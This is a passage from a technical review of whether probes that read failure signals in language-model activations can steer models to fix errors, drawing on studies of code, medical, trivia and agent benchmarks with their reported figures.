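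The advantage was much smaller elsewhere. On Llama 3.1 8B, CorrSteer-A had a ratio of 0.47 on MMLU and raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. On MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with ten options per question, its ratio for Gemma was 0.44 compared with 0.46 for fine-tuning, but it raised accuracy by 0.5 points and fine-tuning by 4.9. Fine-tuning also used a single pass over the 4,000 tasks, and another training recipe might have turned fewer correct answers into wrong ones.

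The ratio also doesn't measure damage outside the benchmark. When Cho and colleagues steered Gemma to refuse harmful requests, the refusal rate on those requests rose from 46% to 60% in one run, but the refusal rate on harmless prompts also rose, from 2.4% to 21.9%.

### Knowledge or answer format

Much of the MMLU gain may come from answer format. Without steering, Gemma-2 2B often gave an answer that was not one of the four letters, which counts as wrong. Cho and colleagues report that steering largely fixed this. When they forced the unsteered model to choose among A, B, C and D, its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 55.4%. Steering reached 56.3% in the same run, so restricting the output was enough to produce more than three-quarters of the gain.

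The same pattern is clearer on MMLU-Pro. When the output was unrestricted, steering raised accuracy from 14.0% to 17.6%. When the model had to pick one of the ten letters, accuracy was already 30.3% without steering, and steering raised it to 31.0%.

Cho and colleagues reply that format is not the main factor. They removed the 11 of 25 features that Neuronpedia's descriptions linked to punctuation, code syntax or structure, and steered with the rest, which concerned subjects like medicine and mathematics. Accuracy was 55.1%, which keeps 89% of the gain. This does not rule out format as the main factor, because a feature with a medical label can still make the model more likely to answer with a bare letter, and 55.1% is slightly below the accuracy without steering when the model was forced to answer with a letter.

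The control experiments rule out an arbitrary disturbance as the cause of the improvement. The choice of features clearly matters, whether the good ones improve the answer or its format. Steering with random features, one per layer as in CorrSteer-A, reduced MMLU accuracy to about 6%. Even when the model was forced to answer with a letter, accuracy was only 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Features chosen with shuffled success labels did about as badly.

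A code model can also lose marks for formatting, for instance by surrounding a correct function with text that the grader cannot run. Fixing this is useful, but a better prompt or a more tolerant grader could also do it. A test of whether adjusting a feature reduces coding errors should therefore correct the formatting first and count only the additional gains.

### Long answers and new tasks

GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, is the benchmark closest to programming because the model must write out several steps that depend on each other. None of the three variants improved on the unsteered model.

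| Method | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| No steering | 54.4% |
| CorrSteer-S | 53.6% |
| CorrSteer-P | 53.1% |
| CorrSteer-A | 40.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 47.0% |

The CorrSteer-A figure is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 24 points. Two runs near 54% and one near 12% would produce those numbers, so the method may have failed badly in one run rather than done moderate harm in all three. The causal test in CorrSteer-P kept the loss to about a point, but it used only 50 problems, so one extra correct answer is enough for a feature to pass.

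Cho and colleagues attribute the failure to constant steering, since different steps of a solution need different adjustments, and suggest varying the strength from token to token. Too little data may also have contributed. They found stable results with 4,000 tasks, but GSM8K supplied only 1,000 for choosing features. MBPP has only about 1,000 tasks in total, so applying the method directly to code would face the same shortage.

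They also applied features chosen on one benchmark to three others. The table shows the change in Gemma's accuracy, in percentage points. BBQ tests social bias. Some of its questions include the answer in their text, while others are ambiguous and do not.

| Features chosen on | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | BBQ, answerable | BBQ, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +4.1 | +5.7 | −0.8 | +4.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | +3.5 | +3.6 | +0.7 | +1.9 |
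| BBQ, answerable | +2.5 | +2.1 | +1.1 | +1.8 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | +1.6 | −3.0 | +0.7 | +3.0 |

Features chosen for one benchmark raised accuracy on another in ten of twelve cases. The MMLU features did better on MMLU-Pro than the features chosen for MMLU-Pro. But all four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and Cho and colleagues warn that features transfer poorly between tasks with different formats. The shared need to answer with a letter could explain much of this transfer, so the results give little reason to expect features to transfer from one kind of programming task to another.

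### Suppressing features that predict failure

The features in all these results predict success. Cho and colleagues also subtracted features that correlated with wrong answers, which is the closest they came to suppressing a failure predictor. Subtracting the single strongest one changed almost nothing. Subtracting one per layer reduced accuracy from 14.0% to 0.7% on MMLU-Pro, from 75.4% to 12.2% on the answerable BBQ questions, and by 2.8 points on MMLU.

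The paper's conclusion that negatively correlated features consistently make performance worse overstates the result. On the other four benchmarks, scores rose slightly after subtraction, by at most 3.2 points. Still, nothing suggests that suppressing features this way is useful for reducing errors.

Their explanation is that such a feature is often active on wrong answers and inactive on right ones. An SAE feature cannot have negative activity, so subtracting it when it is inactive pushes the model into a state it does not normally enter. Another possible reason is that some of the features that correlated with wrong answers on BBQ were labeled as being for making choices and decisions, which a model probably needs in a multiple-choice test. Under either explanation, removing a feature only where it is active might still work, and it would not affect the other answers.

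Someone who supports using features as levers can accept this finding and amplify features that predict success instead. The method still has practical appeal, because choosing and testing the features took about nine minutes on one graphics card, and steering adds less than 0.1% overhead when the model runs. The conference summary of *CorrSteer* compares the method to a dial that a user can tune or turn off without retraining. Turning it off restores the original model exactly. Inspecting it is less reliable, because inspection relies on short descriptions of when a feature is active, and these may not explain why amplifying the feature helps.

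### Correcting security flaws while the model writes

In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) steered code models and varied the steering from token to token. They targeted security flaws rather than failed tests. They used nine classes of flaw, such as path traversal, in which a program lets a user reach files outside the intended folder.

For each class, they trained a linear probe on roughly 50 to 150 examples of secure and vulnerable code. They also computed a correction vector, for example the difference of means or the probe's own weight vector. As the model writes, every probe reads the hidden state at every token. If the probe for class j detects a risk, the method adds that class's correction:

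s' = s + α(t)·Δⱼ

Here s is the hidden state, Δⱼ is the correction and t is the number of tokens written so far. The factor α(t) shrinks exponentially, because repeated corrections would otherwise accumulate and make the output meaningless. The method is gated steering, with a separate gate for each kind of flaw.

They measured security as the share of generated programs in which CodeQL, an automatic code analyser, found none of the main flaws. For ordinary correctness they used the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B were:

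| Method | Secure programs | HumanEval pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Difference of means | 84.0% | 81.4% |
| Probe direction | 84.3% | 82.0% |
| Correction from a small neural network | 85.7% | 81.2% |
| Probe direction without the gate | 81.7% | 77.0% |
| Probe direction without the decay | 85.8% | 69.6% |

The advertised gains of 8.9 points in security and 2.1 points on HumanEval come from different versions of the method. The HumanEval gain is only about three problems out of 164, so it is better evidence that steering did no harm than that it improved correctness. Yu and colleagues suggest that the improvement is real because buggy code is also more likely to be insecure. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* also reports gains in both security and correctness.

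The last two rows are the most useful for the general question. Without the gate, the HumanEval pass rate fell below the unsteered model's, and without the decay it fell by ten points. Steering the model briefly, and only when a probe detected a risk, avoided the damage done by steering it all the time. This supports the reply that Tahimic and Cheng's constant steering was too crude a test.

The evidence for the security gain is weaker than it looks in the table. When Yu and colleagues used the probe direction to push the model toward vulnerable code, the share of secure programs should have fallen, but it rose from 76.8% to 80.4%. That rise is nearly half of the 7.5-point gain from pushing toward secure code. They suggest that the nine corrections partly cancelled each other because the reverse push added them all together, without a gate. Cancellation could explain a weak effect, but not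 an increase in security. Testing random vectors of the same size, with the same gate and decay, would show how much of the gain depends on the direction.

The effect also varied with the model. The best version raised the share of secure programs by 1.2 points in the 3-billion-parameter model and by 0.7 points in the 14-billion-parameter model, although both started from a higher level. When Yu and colleagues applied the corrections to the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, the share rose by 2.7 points at 3 billion parameters, barely changed at 7 billion and fell by 5.4 points at 14 billion.

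HumanEval also cannot show whether the programs that became secure still function correctly, because the security tests used different tasks. A model could avoid a path traversal flaw by leaving out the file access that the user asked for. Detecting that would require running functional tests on the same programs that CodeQL analyses.

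## The case that a readable signal is not a lever

Yu and colleagues gave each class of security flaw its own correction. Researchers who doubt that a general failure direction can reduce errors argue that it is not specific enough. Many different faults can make a program fail, and each needs its own edit. One averaged direction contains only the information that a program is wrong, and a developer who knew only that would still have to find the fault.

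### One verdict, many repairs

Two failing programs can need different kinds of repair. For example, one program should add up the first n numbers in a list, but its loop runs over `range(n - 1)` and misses the last one. Changing `n - 1` to `n` fixes it. Another program should make up an amount of money with as few coins as possible, but it always takes the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, it makes 6 from three coins (4, 1 and 1) instead of two 3s, so it needs a different algorithm. Both programs have the label "fail", so a difference of means averages them together.

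The more kinds of fault there are, the less the average helps with any one of them. Suppose there are K equally common kinds, and each shifts the model's state a distance of 1 away from a working state, in a direction at right angles to all the others. If −e₁ is the shift for the first kind, −e₂ for the second and so on, the difference of means is

d = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_K) / K

As in the earlier example with two kinds of failure, d separates passes from failures perfectly. But adding d to a failure of kind k leaves it at a distance of

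‖e_k − d‖ = √(1 − 1/K)

from the working state, and no other strength brings it closer. With 20 kinds of fault the distance is still 0.97, so the best possible push closes less than 3% of the gap. The same push moves every working program 1/√20, or 0.22, away from where it should be.

Real faults may have something in common, such as the model's uncertainty, and changing it could then affect all of them at once. That wouldn't necessarily fix them, because a model that mistakenly writes `range(n - 1)` is still wrong if it does so with more confidence. A direction that leads from a failed program to its repair would be more useful. Di Cicco looked for one in the change between a model's failed attempt and its second try, but too few second tries succeeded to estimate it.

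### Reading correctness in diffusion models

The most direct test of this argument on code is *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, a September 2026 study in which Miglani and colleagues read and steered diffusion language models. Most code models write from left to right, but a masked diffusion model starts with a sequence of mask tokens, which are placeholders for unknown text. It fills in the masks, keeps a small number of its predictions and repeats until no masks remain (*How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, 2026). It can keep several tokens per step and in any order (*Self-Decomposing Diffusion for Code Generation*, 2026). *Dream-Coder 7B* (2025) introduces one of the models in the study and describes it as sometimes sketching the program before writing the details.

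This way of writing seems well suited to steering because a sign of failure could appear while much of the program is still masked. However, *DSL-LLaDA* (2026) points out that the standard method does not let the model correct a token after unmasking it, so a late warning would have the same limits as in an ordinary model.

Miglani and colleagues collected several attempts at each MBPP+ problem and kept only the problems with both passing and failing attempts. They compared attempts at the same problem, so their probe could not score well just by separating hard problems from easy ones. The probe was a difference of means, averaged over the tokens of the answer. Its best AUROC ranged from about 0.68 to 0.82 across six models.

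In a closer study of one of them, DiffuCoder-7B, the probe scored 0.842. Token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens, scored 0.838 without using the activations. For Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary left-to-right model, the probe scored 0.677 and the model's log-probability for its answer scored 0.703. The probe therefore added little to what the output probabilities showed.

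One test checked whether the probe did more than recognise the style of good code. It used programs with small changes, such as `<` replaced with `<=`, that still compiled. The probe separated passing from failing versions with an AUROC of 0.670 on 392 MBPP+ programs and 0.692 on 334 from HumanEval+, an extended HumanEval. An earlier test on DiffuCoder's own programs gave 0.774. The signal therefore includes something about what a program does. But the probe shows only that a comparison is wrong, not which operator should replace it.

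The DiffuCoder comparison used 95 attempts at 19 problems, so the difference between 0.842 and 0.838 is not meaningful. The researchers also chose the best layer using the same scores they report, which inflates the probe's result. They disclose a fault in how they computed confidence intervals, so they compare only the scores.

### Steering a diffusion model

In the first steering experiment, DiffuCoder had a pass rate of 0.433 without intervention. Pushing toward passing lowered it to 0.388, and pushing toward failure lowered it to 0.298. Under ten random pushes of the same size, the pass rate averaged 0.429.

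In a follow-up, Miglani and colleagues tested eleven conditions on 30 tasks. They steered the model at one layer at every step, with a strength of 0.4 times the average length of the residual stream vector. Tahimic and Cheng used a strength of about a tenth of that length. Some conditions changed only the positions that were still masked. Others used a direction that the researchers had optimised to make the tokens of eight reference solutions more likely.

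| Intervention | Programs that pass | Programs that compile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 26 |
| Probe direction, toward passing | 14 | 24 |
| Probe direction, toward failing | 5 | 16 |
| Probe direction, toward passing, masked positions only | 15 | 25 |
| Probe direction, toward failing, masked positions only | 10 | 21 |
| Random direction | 15 | 22 |
| Random direction, reversed | 14 | 24 |
| Random direction, masked positions only | 16 | 25 |
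| Learned direction | 5 | 9 |
| Learned direction, reversed | 15 | 27 |
| Learned direction, masked positions only | 7 | 12 |

Pushing the model toward passing never beat leaving it unsteered, and the highest score, 16, came from a random direction. The push toward failure broke at least ten of the 15 working programs, while random pushes of the same size changed the total by at most one. The probe direction is therefore connected to something that working code depends on.

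The last column suggests what that might be. Without steering, 26 programs compiled and 15 passed, so 11 ran but gave wrong results. With steering toward failure, 16 compiled and 5 passed, which again leaves 11. Individual programs may have moved between these groups, but the totals suggest that steering mainly produced code that could not run, rather than code with faulty logic. If so, steering the other way would mainly help programs with broken syntax, and only four of the 30 had that problem without steering.

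Another result suggests that the signal is only weakly linked to the code the model writes. Random noise in the activations lowered the probe's AUROC, while DiffuCoder's pass rate stayed fairly stable. If the model relied on this signal to write correct programs, its pass rate would probably have fallen too. However, the two measurements covered different ranges of noise, so this evidence is only suggestive.

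### Errors on questions the model can answer

A correction should be easiest when the model is already close to the right answer. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied this case with Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice medical exam questions. When at least six of the model's ten answers to a training question were right, Liu labelled the long wrong ones "overthinking", a name for the pattern rather than a claim about its cause. A probe distinguished them from correct answers with up to 81.5% accuracy, but was much weaker at distinguishing them from other wrong answers (AUROC 0.672).

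Liu then steered the model on 1,273 test questions in 29 configurations, varying the direction, layer and strength and sometimes combining directions. None raised accuracy by more than 1.8 percentage points, a gain that could be due to chance. Seven lowered it significantly when tested individually, by as much as 12.1 points. In a typical configuration, which used a separate direction for each type of error, accuracy changed by −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to +2.4. The accuracy of a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed by less than a point in all nine configurations tested.

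In the typical configuration, the pushes corrected 32.0% of the wrong answers and spoiled 17.4% of the right ones. At these rates, the formula from Tahimic and Cheng's experiment gives a break-even accuracy of 64.8%. The model's accuracy before steering was 65.1%, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled. Some of these answers would have changed anyway, because Liu sampled at a low temperature rather than at zero. Taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, which confirms that the model could produce many of the right answers it had missed.

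*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) suggests that corrections like these often occur when the model is almost as likely to answer correctly as incorrectly, so that any perturbation could change the answer. The paper examines factual questions that three models first answered wrongly but got right in at least one of five further samples. Steering toward a direction for "unknown" corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these errors in the three models, while steering toward a random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. This is not a full test of a correctness direction, because each model had only 33 to 71 such errors and the "unknown" direction was meant to make the model decline to answer.

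Liu also tested gated steering on 300 of the medical questions. At every token, a probe estimated the chance of a correct answer, and most of the gated versions steered only when the estimate was low.

| Condition | Accuracy | Corrected | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60.0% | – | – |
| Constant steering | 52.0% | 39 | 63 |
| Gate at 0.5 | 57.0% | 37 | 46 |
| Gate at 0.3 | 61.3% | 35 | 31 |
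| Strength scaled by the probe | 62.7% | 45 | 37 |
| Gate at 0.5, probe's own direction | 60.3% | 38 | 37 |

Gating reduced the damage and left the number of corrections about the same, but none of the gains is statistically significant. The gate also worked poorly. Liu had trained the probe on the last token of finished answers, and on unfinished answers it gave a probability below 0.5 at more than 93% of tokens. Even with a threshold of 0.3, the gate steered at 61% of tokens. The test is therefore weak evidence about gates that can pick out the right moments to steer. Yu and colleagues' probes may have been better at this.

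### Clinical triage and trivia

The largest reported gap between reading a signal and using it to correct errors comes from *Interpretability without actionability*, a study of whether models recognise medical emergencies in patient messages. It used 400 cases, 144 of them hazardous. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the hazards (45%), while a probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers tried four ways to use such signals, three on Qwen and one on Steerling-8B, a model with built-in medical concepts that a user can adjust.

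| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts suppressed | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts suppressed | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| 20 SAE features set to typical hazard levels | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Mean difference at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Mean difference at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
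| Mean difference at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Mean difference at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

At low strength, steering along the mean difference did no better than steering along a random direction. At high strength, it corrected about a quarter of the missed hazards and lost few detections, while the random direction at strength 5 did net harm. This is evidence against the claim that readable signals can never be used to change a model's behavior. However, the table covers only hazardous cases. Steering that made the model call everything urgent would also correct missed hazards, and the table would not show the false alarms it caused among the 256 harmless cases.

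The researchers attribute the zeros for the SAE features to later layers that compensate for the change. A simpler explanation is that setting 20 features may have been too small a change to matter, since the SAE had about 1,455 active features per token. Setting random features had no effect either.

The gap between 98% and 45% also overstates how much information the model encoded but did not use. Reading its answers more carefully raised the detection rate from 45% to 73%. One physician also wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that distinguished cases only by who wrote them would score an AUROC of about 0.83.

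*Detection Without Correction* tested seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters on 500 trivia questions. The researchers computed the mean difference between correct and invented answers and added it once, at the last token of the prompt, in the layer where the probe worked best. They used six strengths, from three standard deviations in one direction to three in the other. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected any answers. The probes were also weak, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.73, and in the five largest models, the model's confidence in its answer was a better detector than the probe.

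Trivia is an especially clear example, since knowing that an answer is false does not identify the right city. But correcting exactly zero errors is suspicious, because even the best model got about 180 questions wrong, and random pushes in other experiments corrected a few errors by luck. The single push may have been too weak to change much. Liu checked for this by using the same steering code on refusals. The model went from refusing 4 of 50 borderline requests to refusing as many as 9, so the code could change behaviour.

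### Why harm is easier than repair

A program works only if all its parts are right. If steering the model with a feature independently leaves each of a working program's 50 tokens intact 99% of the time, the program has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, chance of remaining intact. To repair a program with one wrong token, steering must produce the right replacement and leave the other 49 tokens intact. If it produces that replacement 5% of the time, it repairs about 3% of such programs while breaking 39% of the working ones.

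This does not explain why the direction of a push matters. In DiffuCoder, random pushes did little harm, but an equally large push toward failure was destructive. Liu attributes such differences to entanglement, meaning the direction that marks an error also carries part of the computation that produces right answers. Superposition makes this overlap likely, because the model's features are not all at right angles to each other. A probe can still work despite the overlap as long as its reading differs between right and wrong answers, but a push changes everything that uses the direction.

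The best evidence for entanglement comes from Liu's experiment removing the overthinking direction at one layer. The model corrected 131 answers but got 177 previously correct ones wrong, and accuracy fell by 3.6 points. On a subset of 300 questions, removing ten random directions one at a time raised accuracy by an average of 0.3 points. If the overthinking direction had carried only a tendency to err, removing it should have helped. Liu acknowledges that correct reasoning may instead require this direction in its own right, in which case removing it would also make correct answers wrong.

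Liu's other measure is less convincing. The specificity ratio is the share of a direction v that does not lie along the average m of the directions for three types of error:

specificity = ‖v − (v's projection onto m)‖² / ‖v‖²

The ratio was 0.119 for overthinking and 0.999 for refusal, and Liu takes it as a sign of which directions can be used for steering. But a low value shows only that overthinking resembles other errors, not that it overlaps with useful computation. In 4,096 dimensions, almost any unrelated direction, including a random one, would score close to 1. Refusal may be easier to steer because the model decides whether to refuse at the start of its reply, while a reasoned answer has to stay correct over many tokens.

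### The reply from those who expect levers

The DiffuCoder test used only 30 tasks, too few to rule out a modest benefit from steering. If steering changed six outcomes at random, the net result would vary by about 2.4 tasks, or 8 percentage points, so a true gain of five points could easily appear as the observed loss of one task. DiffuCoder is also a different model from the Qwen2.5-Coder versions that gained up to 15.6%. Sample size is less of a concern for Liu, whose larger test rules out gains of more than a few points for most of the configurations.

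They can also object that nearly all these experiments added a fixed direction to the model's activations. Liu instead trained a small neural network to compute a different correction for each state. It corrected 140 answers and spoiled 104, which raised accuracy by 2.8 points (p = 0.025). No other change to the activations in the study produced a significant gain. The result needs replication, because the unsteered model's accuracy ranged from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs.

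*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) describes a more favourable case. When a model has to recall which items in its prompt belong together, a probe can sometimes read the right pairing even though the model answers wrongly, and steering guided by that probe corrects some of the errors. Both researchers also worked on the DiffuCoder study. The two results fit the argument about verdicts, since this probe supplies the right answer rather than only signalling that the model's answer is wrong.

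The third objection is that researchers steered where errors were easiest to read, which need not be where a change does the most good. Sadeghi and Becker tested this for the choice of direction. They compared a range of directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ d

where d is the difference of means and Σ describes how much activations vary within each class. A small λ discounts the noisy parts of the state, and a very large one gives back d. For each direction, they set the strength so that it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In all three models, directions closer to d steered best, while those with a smaller λ read best. For truthfulness, the best reading direction changed the model's preference between true and false answers only 21% to 64% as much as d did.

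This does not explain the negative results on DiffuCoder and trivia, because both studies already steered with a difference of means. They could still have steered at the wrong layer. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* found that, for code, even the best place to read the signal reverses between two benchmarks.

Nwadike and colleagues came closer to answering this objection. They trained a model with 3 million parameters on a puzzle that asks for a target number to be made from six given numbers. They could compute exactly whether the target was still reachable after each step, and probes predicted the final result with an AUROC of up to about 0.94. They used validation problems to choose where and how to steer, and also optimised a vector directly to make correct answers more likely. On 256 new problems, the optimised vector improved at most five answers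 and worsened three. Steering at more points mainly worsened more answers. The result may not hold for larger models, but it shows that an extensive search for a way to steer can fail. The remaining option is to choose sites by their causal effect on the output rather than by how well they predict it.

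## The case for using the signal as a warning

The steering experiments so far tried to repair errors by changing the model's own activations. In a third view, the predictor only signals when to act, and the developer chooses the action separately. After an alarm on `char_frequency`, the developer could steer the model, draw a fresh sample, run tests, pass the task to a stronger model or read the code. It then matters less that the same alarm covers many different faults, because the tests, the stronger model or the developer can find the particular fault. Tahimic and Cheng, who proposed gated steering, also suggest using their predictors as alarms for developer review.

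### When a gate pays

The usual form of gated steering multiplies the push by a number g between 0 and 1 that depends on the model's current state:

x' = x + g(x)·αd

*GAPS* (2026) gives each neuron a gate, so that the method adjusts a neuron only if it generally separates wanted from unwanted text and its current activity looks more like its activity on unwanted text. The simplest gate for code makes one decision per program, and its value depends on how often it flags correct and incorrect programs.

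Let p, f and b be the pass rate, fix rate and break rate as before. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of failing programs that the gate flags, which is another name for recall. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of passing programs that it flags. Out of all tasks, a share (1 − p)·TPR fail and get steered, and steering fixes a fraction f of those. A share p·FPR pass and get steered anyway, and steering breaks a fraction b of those. So

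net change = (1 − p)·TPR·f − p·FPR·b

and the gate helps only when

FPR/TPR < (1 − p)f / (pb)

The next table uses Tahimic and Cheng's rates, f = 4.04% and b = 14.66%. The limits are calculated here from those rates and do not appear in their paper.

| Pass rate before steering | Highest FPR/TPR at which the gate breaks even |
|---|---|
| 21.6% | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.03 |

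A mediocre predictor is enough when the pass rate is 30%, but at 90% the gate has to flag failing programs more than 30 times as often as passing ones.

The calculation assumes that steering fixes and breaks the flagged programs at the average rates, which probably overstates the gate's benefit. Steering may break working programs more easily when they resemble failures, and the failures with the strongest signal may be the hardest to fix.

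Equivalently, in terms of precision, steering a group of programs helps if more than b/(f + b) of them (78% here) fail, whatever the overall pass rate. Gemma's fail predictor is below this threshold, because only 70% of the programs it flags fail. The gate would do better to steer the 123 programs that the pass predictor left unmarked, 84% of which failed. At the average fix and break rates, steering those would fix about four programs and break about three.

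Even a perfect gate on this feature would raise Gemma's pass rate only from 29.9% to 32.7%, by keeping all 11 repairs and breaking no correct code. Because a gate can only prevent damage, any further repairs would have to come from the push itself, and Tahimic and Cheng had already picked the strength with the highest fix rate.

Gated steering would fix very few of a strong model's failures. Suppose a predictor has an AUROC of 0.84 and its scores follow bell curves of equal width for passing and failing programs. At a 90% pass rate, the gate could flag only about 8% of the failures before steering broke as many programs as it fixed. In 1,000 tasks with 100 failures, that is eight failures flagged, and steering would fix about a third of one program on average.

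### Accurate predictors that made poor gates

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tested a gate with that same AUROC of 0.84 but used steering for a different purpose. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer often interrupt it with a "Wait" and check their work. Vitenko added a fixed direction at paragraph breaks to make Qwen3-1.7B check less and reach its answer sooner. On the 1,319 problems of the GSM8K test set, this reduced token use by 45.8% and accuracy by 0.82 points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 7 points, possibly because some of the suppressed checks would have caught errors.

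A gate could in principle preserve those checks. Vitenko trained a probe to predict, at each paragraph break, whether the model was about to start a check that would correct a wrong answer. When the probe's score was high, the gate switched steering off for that break and the next three. For comparison, Vitenko also switched steering off at about the same share of breaks, chosen at random.

On 400 hard mathematics questions, accuracy was 86.75% with the gate and 87.75% with random skipping, a difference that could be due to chance (95% interval −2.7 to +0.6 points). The gate also saved fewer tokens (20.1% against 29.5%). It kept twice as many useful checks per solution as random skipping (0.48 against 0.24), but also 2.6 times as many redundant ones (7.6 against 2.9), which used the extra tokens.

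Most of the gate's alarms were false because useful checks were rare. Only 769 of the 150,501 paragraph breaks in Vitenko's data, about 0.5%, came just before one. On held-out solutions, the gate fired at 10% of the breaks and caught 37% of those that preceded a useful check, nearly four times as many as random firing would catch. These figures imply that about one alarm in 50 was right, which the AUROC does not show.

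The result matters for strong code models, whose failures are also rare, although it concerns mathematics solutions rather than programs and saving tokens rather than fixing errors. Vitenko's control, random gating at the same rate, is also useful because only that comparison can show that a gate picks good moments. Yu and colleagues found that gated steering did less harm than constant steering when they corrected security flaws, but steering less often would reduce harm even if the gate fired at random. The same doubt applies to Liu's gates on medical questions, which reduced the damage without a reliable gain.

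Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, found that a much better predictor could still do serious harm. They studied agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. A small separate model, the critic, read the steps and predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a written warning. Neither intervention changes any activations. The table gives success rates without the critic and with the best of four versions of the intervention.

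| Agent | HotPotQA (questions) | ALFWorld (household tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

The intervention hurt or did nothing where agents usually succeeded, and helped slightly where they usually failed. This fits the formula. Vasudev and colleagues use a version that combines the predictor and the action, in which the recovery rate corresponds to TPR·f and the disruption rate to FPR·b. MiniMax was by far the most easily disrupted on HotPotQA, although the critic predicted its failures almost as well as those of the other two. The researchers estimate that even perfect prediction would add only 4 to 8 points, because correcting an agent mid-run is itself disruptive.

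The paper recommends a pilot on 50 tasks before deployment. With Qwen on ALFWorld, the intervention recovered about 12% of failing runs and disrupted about 56% of successful ones, so the agent had to fail more than 82% of the time for the intervention to help. It failed 89% of the time, and the full test showed a gain of 2.8 points. A pilot of this size takes little effort but gives only rough estimates. An agent that succeeds on 11% of 50 tasks succeeds on about five, and the estimated disruption rate depends entirely on those five. For a coding model that passes most tasks, the pilot would instead have too few failures to estimate the recovery rate.

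### Learning from what the action achieved

If some failures are beyond repair, a gate trained to recognise failure can intervene where it won't help. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) instead trained a trigger on the measured effect of intervening. They recorded 1,864 agent runs, then returned to every step before the last and tried each of four interventions, letting the agent finish each time and measuring the change in the final score. This took about 82,000 extra runs, or 44 for each original.

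The paper calls these interventions steering, but all four insert a text message into the agent's context, and none changes the model's activations:

- Reflection has the agent's own model write a short assessment of its progress.
- Critic feedback has a second agent check the work in a copy of the environment and propose a corrected step.
- Stronger-model assistance has a larger model write the next action.
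- Memory-based guidance has the agent's model compare the run with a list of its typical mistakes and write advice.

The trigger also uses no hidden states, only 14 measures of uncertainty calculated from the model's token probabilities, such as entropy and the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own step is right. It uses these measures to estimate how much a message at each step would change the score, and sends one only if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Li and colleagues set the threshold with a harm budget, a target for the share of successful runs that the trigger may disturb, which amounts to choosing the FPR directly. They tried budgets from 5% to 30%.

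Their final system, VoS, uses memory-based guidance. It can act during a run, or afterwards by returning to an earlier step.

| Benchmark | Agent | No action | Acting after the run | Acting during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Gemma-4-31B | 69.0 | 73.4 | 73.6 |
| AppWorld | Qwen3.6-35B | 65.5 | 66.5 | 66.6 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma-4-31B | 74.5 | 85.2 | 82.6 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6-35B | 52.5 | 78.4 | 71.1 |
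| WebShop | Gemma-4-31B | 66.7 | 72.3 | 72.6 |
| WebShop | Qwen3.6-35B | 62.5 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

Scores rose in all 12 settings, by 7.8 points on average. But Qwen's household tasks account for nearly half of the total gain, and the median gain is about 5 points. AppWorld is the benchmark closest to programming, since the agent writes Python against simulated apps and unit tests check the result. Gemma gained more than 4 points there. Qwen gained about 1 point, which is little more than one task, since each split has 129 test tasks.

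Some of the improvement also comes from running the agent again. Li and colleagues reran the agent from the same steps without adding a message and subtracted the resulting change. On ALFWorld, Gemma's gain from acting after the run fell from 10.7 points to 5.0. On AppWorld, Qwen's gain from acting during the run disappeared. This is another case where an unmodified rerun does not reproduce the original result, even at temperature 0.

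The training target mattered most when the trigger acted after the run. Gemma scored 69.0% on AppWorld with no action. With a trigger that acted after the run, it scored 69.3% when Li and colleagues trained the trigger on which runs failed, and 73.4% when they trained it on measured outcomes. With a trigger that acted during the run, the scores were 72.5% and 73.6%. In runs that a message could rescue, the first mistake usually came in the last third, but a message was most useful around the middle, so locating the mistake did not show where to put the message.

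This is the best evidence that a warning system can improve results, although it doesn't directly test activation steering. A researcher could apply the same design to a code model by running each task with and without a push at several points, scoring every program with tests and training the gate on the differences. The gate would then learn which programs a push repairs, which would remove the need for the formula's assumption of average rates. Each model, benchmark and type of intervention would require a new set of runs.

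### Choosing the action to fit the failure

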